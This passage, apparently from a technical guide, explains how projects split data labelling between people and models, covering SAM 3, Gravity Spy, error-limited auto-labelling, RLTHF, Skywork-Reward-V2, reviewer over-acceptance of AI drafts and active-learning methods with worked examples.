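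### Dividing the work by step: SAM 3

Machine drafts should work better for outlines, because people can judge an outline much faster than they can draw one. Meta relied on this to build SAM 3, a model that outlines every object in an image matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The paper, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), describes how Meta divided the labelling between people and machines.

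1. One model proposes phrases for an image. Some name things that are not there, because SAM 3 also has to learn when to outline nothing.
2. Another model, in later rounds SAM 3 itself, outlines everything that seems to match a phrase.
3. In a first check, a person accepts or rejects each outline, depending on its quality and whether it fits the phrase.
4. In a second check, a person decides whether the outlines cover every matching object.
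5. If they don't, a person adds, removes or redraws outlines by hand.

At first people did both checks, and the project labelled 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Meta then used the checkers' answers to train versions of its language model Llama 3.2 to do the checks, while people kept making the corrections. This roughly doubled throughput, and the next phase added 122 million pairs.

The researchers timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink. They had not trained SAM 3 or the checking models on this subject. The averages in the table reflect Meta's main dataset, in which 88.5% of the phrases match nothing in the image.

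| Method | Average time per phrase | Phrases with matching objects | Phrases without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything from scratch | 90 seconds | 236 seconds | 71 seconds |
| A person starts from the model's outlines | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| People do the two checks, then correct failures | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Models do the two checks, people correct failures | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Drafts alone saved only 4 of the 90 seconds. Separating the checks from the corrections saved another 36 seconds, and handing the checks to models saved 27 more.

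About 86% of the total saving came from phrases with nothing to outline. These took people 71 seconds each, partly because labellers had to find out what an unfamiliar food was before they could say it was absent. For phrases with matching objects, the full system was only about one and a half times as fast as a person working from scratch. A hospital that outlines tumours in patients known to have them should therefore expect a speedup closer to one and a half times than to the fourfold average.

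On video, the model's drafts made labelling slower. Labelling one phrase in one video took a person 38 minutes from scratch and 54 minutes when checking and correcting drafts. The drafts helped people find 9% more objects, but the time per object still rose by more than a quarter.

Carion and colleagues report that the checking models were about as accurate as people, or better. They also trained SAM 3 on three versions of the food data: unchecked drafts, drafts that models had checked, and drafts that people had checked and corrected. The unchecked drafts helped least. When the researchers mixed in general data that people had worked on, the model-checked drafts did almost as well as the human-corrected ones, and with enough data they caught up. Without the general data, the human-corrected drafts stayed well ahead, mainly because nobody had added the objects missing from the model-checked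 ones.

The model that checked outlines worked on new subjects without further training, but the one that checked for missing objects needed some new human labels for each one.

### Dividing the work by item: Gravity Spy

Gravity Spy, a project that classifies glitches (bursts of noise) in gravitational-wave detectors, uses a model's confidence to decide which volunteers see each glitch. Zevin and colleagues describe how a glitch moves through the system.

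1. Software detects a burst of excess power and makes four pictures of it, covering between half a second and four seconds, because glitches vary in length.
2. An image classifier gives a probability for each class it knows.
3. If the classifier is confident, the glitch goes to beginners, who choose among only a few classes. Less certain glitches go to more experienced volunteers.
4. The project combines the classifier's score with the volunteers' answers, taking into account which classes each volunteer tends to confuse. It retires the glitch when the combined score passes a threshold.
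5. If volunteers reach no agreement after a set number of answers, the glitch moves to a more advanced level. At the top level, volunteers look for unexplained glitches that resemble each other and may form a new class.

New volunteers start with only two named classes and unlock others by classifying gold-standard glitches correctly. Retired glitches become training data for the classifier.

SWAP's formula shows roughly how many volunteer labels a classifier can save. A volunteer might recognise 90% of the glitches in a class called "whistles" and mistake 5% of other glitches for whistles. If the classifier gives a glitch a 90% probability of being a whistle and this volunteer agrees, the probability rises to 99.4%. Without a classifier, if the probability started at 5%, three such volunteers would have to agree to raise it above 99%.

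A wrong machine score does little harm if it is modest, but an overconfident one can outweigh several volunteers who are right. If the classifier gives a label a 90% probability and one volunteer disagrees, the probability falls to 49%. If the classifier starts at 99.9%, three such volunteers must disagree to bring the probability down to 54%.

Gravity Spy's classifier was sometimes overconfident. The team had planned to promote volunteers for agreeing with the classifier's most confident labels, so that nobody would spend time on glitches whose class was already known. Some of those labels were wrong, so the team used glitches classified by experts instead. New kinds of glitch may be part of the problem. In 2023, the classifier had 23 classes while volunteers could choose among 27, and a classifier can only assign a glitch to one of the classes it was trained on. Volunteers at every level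 can therefore answer "none of the above".

### Setting a limit on errors

Teams that let a machine label some items alone have to choose how confident the machine must be. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for choosing this threshold from data. The user sets the largest acceptable share of wrong labels and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, say 5% for each.

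1. A model labels every item and gives an uncertainty score for each label.
2. Experts label a small random sample.
3. For each possible threshold, the method uses the sample to estimate how many wrong labels would remain if the model labelled everything below the threshold and experts labelled the rest. It adds a margin in case the sample was lucky.
4. Experts label every item from the point where this estimate first exceeds 5%.

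Suppose the sample has 500 items. Among those with an uncertainty up to 0.2, the model got 15 wrong, which is 3% of the whole sample. In the simplest version of the method, the margin is

1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) = 0.013

so the estimate is 4.3%, and the model can keep these items. Up to an uncertainty of 0.3, the model got 22 wrong, or 4.4%. The margin raises that to 5.9%, which is too many. The threshold must lie somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

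The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, although experts then have to label nearly everything. Candès and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three text tasks and with an older image classifier on photographs. The table compares the method with a fixed rule that experts label every item with an uncertainty of at least 10%.

| Task | Errors if the model labels everything | Expert labels saved with a 5% error limit | Expert labels saved by the fixed rule | Errors under the fixed rule |
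|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% | 63% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 50% | 7% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% | 60% | 3% |

The fixed rule did at least as well on two tasks but broke the 5% limit on the other two, and a project could not have known in advance which result it would get. On the text tasks, experts still had to label 72% to 86% of the items, because GPT-4o was poor at detecting its own mistakes. Combining two models helped much more than using either one alone. For political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while a router that learned how much to trust each model on each article saved 42%. Both models are now old, and more accurate ones should save more.

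The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, as *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) also makes clear. The errors can therefore all fall in one class, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless for rare objects. A model that labelled every main-belt asteroid "inactive" would mislabel about one in 10,000, well within the 5% limit, but would find no active asteroids.

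### Routing preference comparisons

When a model labels preference comparisons, a project can look for its mistakes by training a second model on the labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every pair of answers, then train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.

Where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label, the label is usually right, and the method keeps it. Where the reward model strongly favours the other answer, the label conflicts with a pattern that holds across most of the data, so the method reverses it. People label the pairs with the next-lowest agreement, where the reward model shows little preference or only weakly favours the other answer. The method then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, and repeats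 the process.

The researchers tested this on a dataset of conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and one of summaries (TL;DR), using the human labels already in the datasets. On conversations, GPT-4o agreed with the human preferences 75% of the time, and reward models reached 90% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 79% to 88%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen conversations brought about a sixteenth of the gain.

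Human labels make up so little of the data that machine labels can outweigh them. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out doubtful machine labels. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 75.8% without these two measures, and to 87.7% with them.

These results may be hard to match with live labellers. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labellers' choices only about 72% of the time, so 90% suggests the preferences in this test were unusually consistent. With noisier labels, the reward model would be less able to distinguish GPT-4o's mistakes from ordinary disagreement.

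Routing also affects whose preferences a model learns. A model that predicts what people want may do well for most users and badly for a few, and a router that maximises average accuracy has no reason to help those few in particular. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on earlier work by Miranda and colleagues, in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. Their method asks for the human label that brings the largest estimated gain, which is approximately proportional to

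expected error of the machine's label × weight of the person × (quality of that person's labels so far + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The number ρ sets how much extra weight the method gives to people whose preferences the machine predicts badly. When ρ is 1, they get no extra weight. The researchers also tested −5, which makes the exponent −6. If one person's labels have a quality of 0.9 and another's 0.7, a comparison for the second person then counts about two and a half times as much. A developer can also give more weight to particular users, such as students who prefer guiding questions to short answers.

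The method doesn't have the right answer to compare with the machine's prediction, so it estimates the machine's error from the average prediction of three other models. Suppose the machine gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred. If the other models' average is also 90%, the expected error is 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If their average is 30%, the expected error is 0.57, which makes the comparison a good candidate for a human label. The method works only where the models disagree, and Kohli's results suggest that the models may well share some of the mistakes that people would need to correct.

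Having people label 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on machine labels and policies trained only on correct labels. The tests of these policies used invented people, whose synthetic preferences are probably more consistent than those of real users.

### Extending a few human labels to many

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels as examples for the machines that did most of the labelling. Researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference comparisons from more than 40 public sources. These comparisons already had labels, but many came from language models and many were wrong, so the researchers had to decide which to trust.

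The work began with eight rounds, all following the same steps, in which people and models labelled together. The researchers kept two sets of comparisons, a "gold" set labelled by people and a larger "silver" set labelled by language models.

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold comparison, search the unchecked pool for similar ones. If the reward model chose the wrong answer, take eight. If it chose the right one with probability p, take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
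3. Have several language models label the comparisons found. Their instructions include similar comparisons from the gold set, with the human labels. Each model answers several times, and the most common answer wins.
4. Add the new labels to the two sets.

The rule in step 2 concentrates the work where the reward model is weak. It adds one new comparison for each gold comparison the model gets right with 90% confidence, four for each it gets right with 60% confidence, and eight for each it gets wrong.

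After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million comparisons, and human labelling stopped. They then ran the best reward model so far on the rest of the pool. They kept existing labels that matched its predictions and used language models, again guided by human examples, to decide the others. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the data further, leaving 26 million comparisons.

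Many of the 14 million rejected labels were probably the wrong way round. When the researchers reversed the rejected labels and added those comparisons to the training data, their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately in the first round. Letting language models filter the data without human examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than letting them label without examples. A small amount of human labelling therefore made a large difference, although the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the comparison over all eight rounds.

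How people labelled also made a large difference. In another test, the starting model scored 71.0.

| What labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes from a language model on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Machines therefore helped to produce even the best labels. Labellers had to search for facts and have a language model run any code, but they had to make the final judgement themselves. This care presumably makes each comparison take longer, but it suits this method because each human label influences many machine labels, so a mistake can spread.

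Having more comparisons did not make up for lower quality. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons gave no improvement over the starting model. About 290,000 filtered ones were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

### Leaving the judging to models

At the far end of this range, people write down what they want and models do all the judging. Constitutional AI used a language model to judge which answers were harmless, but people still judged which were helpful, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

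*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) leaves the comparisons to a language model, and nobody looks at them during training. Before training starts, a person describes the goals in words. The model then compares pairs of recordings of the system's behaviour and picks the one that better fits the goals. If it answers that it is unsure, the method discards the pair.

The main attraction of AI feedback is its price, which Lambert estimates at less than a hundredth of that of human labels. It is also fast, so a developer can have labels on the newest policy's answers at once instead of waiting a week. Researchers use it for experiments they could not otherwise afford. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of choosing pairs of answers, used a language model as the judge for this reason and makes clear that the aim was not to replace human judgement entirely.

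How much quality a developer loses depends on the task. Xu and colleagues trained policies on four sets of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | Conversations: share of comparisons won | Summaries: share won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
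| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good as people's for summaries, at a small fraction of the cost, but brought no improvement for conversations. The mixed labels did better than the purely human ones on both tasks, which the researchers attribute to the method leaving out noisy labels. The judge was a language model, so it may have favoured policies trained partly on another model's labels.

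When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds of their method on conversations without any human labels, accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's at the start. Each new reward model was trained on labels that the previous one had selected, so the process could not detect differences between GPT-4o's judgments and people's preferences. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that such a mismatch affects some people more than others, since models predict some people's preferences much less accurately.

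The more successful cases have a way to correct the AI judge. Meta trained its checking models on people's answers to narrow questions, and DeepSeek trained its proof verifier on experts' scores before it stopped using human labels. In both cases, people first showed the model what a good judgement looked like, and the questions were largely factual. For helpfulness or tact, a developer who relies on AI feedback should at least compare a sample of it with human labels for each important kind of prompt and user, because a judge that does well on average can still be usually wrong for one group.

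### Reviewers who accept the draft

Having people review the machine's labels is a limited safeguard, because reviewers tend to accept what they see. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The crowd that worked without suggestions chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, while crowds that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87%.

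This changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided crowds labelled four of the 200 quotes as being about basing a decision on data, while one of the groups that saw suggestions labelled 19 that way. It also made GPT-4 look much better, with an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Labellers also agreed with each other more. When the suggested themes were already highlighted on the screen, all five people agreed on 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% without suggestions. A project that uses agreement as a sign of quality would have mistaken this for better labelling.

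The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. A second experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and put in mistakes like those language models make.

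Reviewers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A majority vote among three such reviewers would catch even fewer of these, about 23%. But the 31% comes from very few tables, so it may reflect those tables more than this type of mistake in general.

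Half of the reviewers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones than the other reviewers did, and their overall accuracy was about the same, 68% compared with 66%. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more mistakes than sceptics did, so a project's choice of reviewers can affect its labels even when the answers are matters of fact.

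More than half of the figures in the scored part of the experiment were wrong, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would behave in a project where the drafts are 95% right. They might pay less attention, or they might notice the rare mistake more easily because it stands out.

Over-acceptance also weakens the methods for deciding how much to leave to machines. Candès and colleagues' limit on errors depends on the sample that experts label at the start. If the experts see the model's labels first and accept some of the wrong ones, the method will undercount the model's errors and let it label more than it should. A project can prevent this by having people label the sample without seeing the model's labels. For a sample of 500 tumour outlines at 10 minutes each, that would take about 83 hours, compared with 17 hours for checking the model's outlines.

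## Choosing which items people label

A project can save labelling time by letting machines label the items they can, and by skipping items that would teach its model little. Active learning uses the model's current state to choose which items people label next, which in simple cases greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

Suppose that galaxies brighter than some unknown cut-off show spiral arms and fainter ones do not. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a project wants to find the cut-off to within one thousandth. If people label randomly chosen galaxies, the cut-off lies between the brightest labelled galaxy without visible arms and the faintest labelled one with them. After 1,000 labels, these two galaxies differ in brightness by about two thousandths on average, so the midpoint between them is typically within one thousandth of the cut-off.

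A project that chooses its galaxies can start by labelling one at 0.5. If that galaxy shows arms, the cut-off is lower, and the next galaxy to label is at 0.25. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024. Finding the cut-off to within one millionth would take 20 chosen labels or about a million random ones.

### Scores for choosing items

A real model has millions of parameters rather than a single cut-off, so nobody can halve the possibilities exactly. Projects instead score each item by estimating how much its label would help.

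Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose class the model is least sure of. A common measure is the entropy of the model's prediction,

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the classes. If the model gives a galaxy a 70% chance of being a spiral, the entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88. At 99% it is only 0.08, and at 52% it is 0.999, just below the maximum of 1 for two classes. The project would label the 52% galaxy first, then the 70% one, and probably never the 99% one.

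Entropy doesn't show why the model is unsure. Suppose a project trains ten models on different random samples of its labels. For one galaxy, all ten predict a 50% chance of a spiral. For another, five predict 95% and five predict 5%. The average is 50% both times, but the first galaxy may simply be blurred, while a label for the second would show which five models were right. Committee-disagreement sampling, also known as query by committee, looks for the second kind. One common score is

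disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The first galaxy scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the second scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

Diversity sampling picks items that differ from each other and from those already labelled, for example by grouping similar items in the pool into clusters and taking some from each. Many methods combine it with one of the other scores. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes an algorithm that selects for diversity and usefulness together, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the result.

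Scores based on a model's predictions require a model, so a project usually labels some random items first to train one. A language model can now serve as that first model, given only a written description of the classes. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) surveys systems in which language models choose the items to label, write new ones or supply cheaper labels.

### Why the ideal gain shrinks

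Halving works only if every label is right, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If labellers are right 80% of the time, all ten answers are right only 11% of the time. Asking 13 people about each galaxy and taking the majority raises that to 93%, but uses 130 answers instead of ten. Real labels may be even noisier, because people often disagree about the items a model classifies with low confidence.

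A model can be uncertain about an item because something is wrong with the item. For example, it may be very uncertain about an image crossed by a satellite trail, but labelling that image won't help it learn about galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo* reports that in a recent round of the project, most volunteers put about 9% of the images in a class for stars, image faults and bad framing. Choosing items by uncertainty alone can use a large share of the labels on such outliers.

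Labelling in batches also loses some of the gain. If the project chooses all ten galaxies before seeing any labels, its best option is to space them evenly, which locates the cut-off to within 1/11 of the range. Two batches of five locate it to within 1/36, and five batches of two to within 1/243. A batch chosen by uncertainty alone may also contain many near-copies of the same item.

Few projects can retrain after every label. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Respondents reported waiting from less than a minute to a week between rounds of labelling, and more than half would accept a wait of a day. The most common obstacle in active learning was items that were hard to label. If chosen items take twice as long to label as random ones, a method that needs a third as many labels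 cuts total labelling time by only a third.

### Finding misleading adverts

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method Google uses to find adverts that break its rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait, so an expert labelling randomly chosen adverts would mostly be wasting their time.

1. A language model receives a description of clickbait and labels a large number of adverts. Many of these labels are wrong, because the model has had no training on the task.
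2. Software groups the adverts labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar items, and does the same separately for the harmless ones. Where clusters from the two groups overlap, the model is probably confusing the classes.
3. Within the overlaps, the software finds pairs of adverts that are very similar but have different labels, and experts label both. If there are too many pairs, those that cover more of the range of adverts come first.
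4. The researchers split the experts' labels at random, using one part to train the model and the other to test it. They repeat the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or stops improving.

The pairs in step 3 are informative because they lie near the boundary between the classes, and diverse because they come from different parts of it.

The researchers compared this method with training on about 100,000 crowd labels. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

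kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Model and task | Trained on about 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on a few hundred chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

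If the model and the experts both call 40% of the adverts clickbait, a kappa of 0.36 means they agree on 69% of the adverts, and a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on 79%. The experts' agreement with each other on the easier task, 0.81, would be 91%. The larger model therefore improved a good deal but remained well below the experts. The smaller model did no better with the chosen labels than with the crowd's, though it needed far fewer of them.

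The experiment used roughly 250 training labels for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the easier one, which is 220 to 400 times fewer than 100,000. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which the post gives no detailed results. Experts also labelled 150 to 250 adverts for testing, and two experts rated each advert. In total, the experts made about 800 judgements for the harder task and 1,300 for the easier one. The method therefore saves money if an expert's judgement costs less than about 125 crowd answers for the harder task, or about 80 for the easier one.

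It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the adverts. Experts also labelled the chosen adverts, and the crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang found that the experts need to agree at about 0.8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably. The balance of classes also changed, with clickbait and other violations rising from about 5% to about 40%. Having experts label a third set of random adverts would have separated these effects. Choosing must have helped with the balance, since 250 random adverts would have included only two or three that were clickbait.

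### Choosing galaxies during a live project

Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, which ran from October 2022 to May 2023, used active learning while volunteers were classifying images. At least 40 volunteers first classified each of 16,671 images, and astronomers trained the Zoobot model on their answers. The project then used Zoobot to help choose which of another 30,676 images to show volunteers.

The astronomers stopped showing an image if Zoobot predicted, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 20% of volunteers would see a disk or other features in it. Volunteers therefore saw fewer smooth, round galaxies and more complicated ones. Every week, the astronomers retrained Zoobot on all the answers so far and applied it again, so a removed galaxy could return if its prediction changed.

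Zoobot removed 78% of the images early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. The average number of volunteers per image fell from 40 to 14, so the same amount of volunteer work covered about 2.9 times as many images. The actual rate rose by a factor of only 2.4, from 153 images a day to 370, because fewer volunteers took part in the second phase. Initial tests had suggested a factor of five.

The project also searched for gravitational lenses. Zoobot did not predict answers to the question about rare features, so the rule for removing images did not account for rare features. It could remove a smooth galaxy with a faint arc beside it before enough people had looked at it. Near the end, the team put 22,587 images without a full set of answers into a phone app, where people answered only whether there was a lens. Of the 57 lenses that the project and its experts eventually identified, 21 were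 found only in the app.

The second search took much less labelling than Zoobot had saved. It needed at most about ten quick yes-or-no answers per image, or about 226,000 in total, while Zoobot had saved about 800,000 sets of answers to the longer questionnaire. A project that skipped the second search would have missed over a third of its lenses without knowing it.

### Finding confident mistakes

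Uncertainty sampling has a similar weakness, because it can miss items that the model is confident about but gets wrong. Lightman and colleagues used maths problems with known answers, so they could find such mistakes by choosing solutions that their current reward model scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each solution, and a labeller could mark the error.

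To measure the benefit, they again used their large reward model in place of human labellers. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more for each. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. Training on randomly chosen solutions would take about 2.6 times as many labelled solutions to get the same result.

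The gain seemed to shrink when the researchers chose 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, probably because such a large share left less room to be selective. Retraining the small model during the process, as active learning normally requires, made it unstable and brought no improvement, and they could not find out why.

Most projects have no answer key, but they can use the labels they already have to choose what to label next. Skywork, for example, searches for comparisons similar to those its reward model got wrong.

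### Choosing which answers to compare

With preference comparisons, a developer can choose the answers as well as the prompts. If the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs. Many of these pairs, such as two answers that differ only in wording, would teach the reward model almost nothing.

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared four ways of collecting comparisons for a policy with 9 billion parameters.

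| Algorithm | Answers compared | When the models learn | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | Once, after all the comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | From scratch after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | The current policy's | A small update after every 64 comparisons | Random, from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | The current policy's | A small update after every 64 comparisons | The most uncertain pair, from 16 answers |

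In earlier attempts at online training, the policy tended to collapse, suddenly getting worse after a while. In this method, the signal for an answer is the predicted probability that people would prefer it to the other answer, minus one half. An answer with a 60% chance of being preferred gets +0.1 and becomes more likely, while the other gets −0.1 and becomes less likely. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse.

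To estimate uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network starts from different random values and scores every answer. Training on comparisons makes the networks' scores more similar for the kinds of answer those comparisons cover, so the networks continue to differ mainly where data are scarce.

The algorithm applies committee disagreement to pairs of answers. For each pair, every network gives a probability that people would prefer the first answer, and the algorithm picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. The variance is 0.16 if half the networks give 90% and half give 10%, but zero if they all give 50%. One test prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Both answers in the least informative pair called it positive, while in the most informative pair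 one answer was "positive" and the other "neutral".

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline algorithm with 200,000. Some of this tenfold gain came from comparing the current policy's answers, since the online algorithm also did much better than the offline one even when its pairs were chosen at random. Developers who already buy new comparisons every week get part of that benefit, so they should expect less than a tenfold improvement from switching to the information-directed algorithm.

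The abstract also gives a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of comparisons and the win rate is measured against the starting model. They then extended both curves far beyond the data, until a million chosen comparisons matched a billion offline ones. Together with the measured result, this implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, a million comparisons would match only about 230 million, so a small error in the fit changes the answer a great deal.

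The choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. It picked each winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so its choices were noisy, but they reflected only one set of preferences and came immediately. At 800 comparisons a day, people take about two hours to label a batch of 64, so a developer would need labellers working continuously while the model trained. Lambert's weekly deliveries are closer to the periodic algorithm.

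### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested similar rules and found that the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for training a policy. Thirty language models of different sizes answered each prompt, and each rule picked two of the answers for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then trained a policy on these comparisons by direct preference optimisation, and separately trained a reward model on them.

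| Pair chosen | Improvement in the policy (points out of 100) | Improvement in the reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One probably good and one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

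The researchers disregard differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing random ones for reward models, and clearly worse for policies.

Pairs with a large expected difference in quality did well at both. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. These pairs give a clearer training signal. When two answers are about equally good, the judge's choice between them is partly chance, and the policy learns to avoid an answer that has little wrong with it.

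The last row of the table shows the result of assuming that a large model's answer is better than a small model's, which requires no labelled comparisons. This produced the best policy, but the reward model trained this way was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and the policy advantage largely disappeared with two other training methods.

The two studies agree better than they seem to. In Asghari and colleagues' system, people labelled the pairs the reward model was unsure about, and those labels trained the reward model. The policy also learned from other pairs, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, which gave it clear contrasts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained the policy directly on the uncertain pairs. A developer should therefore choose pairs according to what the labels will train.

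### Choosing which problems need an answer

With verifiable rewards, someone has to supply a correct answer for every problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied the case where a developer can pay for answers to only 20% of the problems. For the rest, their method treats the policy's own most common answer as correct. Training on such guesses alone works for a while and then collapses, because wrong guesses reward wrong answers, which makes those answers more common and the next guesses worse.

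A correct answer is most useful on problems where it would change the training signal most. Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gives the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The most common answer, 12, becomes the guess. The training method scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of the eight attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation.

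| Attempts | Signal if 12 is correct | Signal if 15 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five that answer 12 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Two that answer 15 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| One that answers 9 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If the correct answer is 15, training on the guess rewards the wrong attempts and discourages the right ones. The researchers measure the harm by the distance between the two columns over all eight attempts, which is 5.3 here. If the correct answer is 20, which none of the attempts gave, the correct signal is zero for every attempt. The distance is only 2.8, because the policy has no successful attempt to learn from. If the guess is right, the distance is zero and paying for the answer would be a waste.

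Nobody can calculate this distance without knowing the correct answer, so the method predicts it. One small classifier estimates how likely each guess is to be right, using evidence such as the distribution and length of the attempts' answers. The method keeps the guesses rated most reliable. A second classifier estimates the distance for the other problems. The method pays people to answer those with the largest estimates and drops the rest.

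The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of policy.

| Correct answers used | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the new method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing items by entropy was no better than choosing them at random, and neither helped much. The new method closed 55% to 88% of the gap between having no answers and having all of them.

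Some of that came from dropping doubtful guesses. When the researchers chose problems by the true distance but kept every remaining guess, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored only 39.5, less than when they used the predicted distance and dropped some problems. The random and entropy methods also improved when training used only the problems with bought answers. A wrong guess left in the training data does more harm than an uninformative label, which only wastes money.

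### Gains that do not carry over

These successes come from methods that their developers had tuned and tested on data with known labels, which a new project can't do. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested how reliably standard methods work and what happens when somebody uses the chosen data to train a different model.

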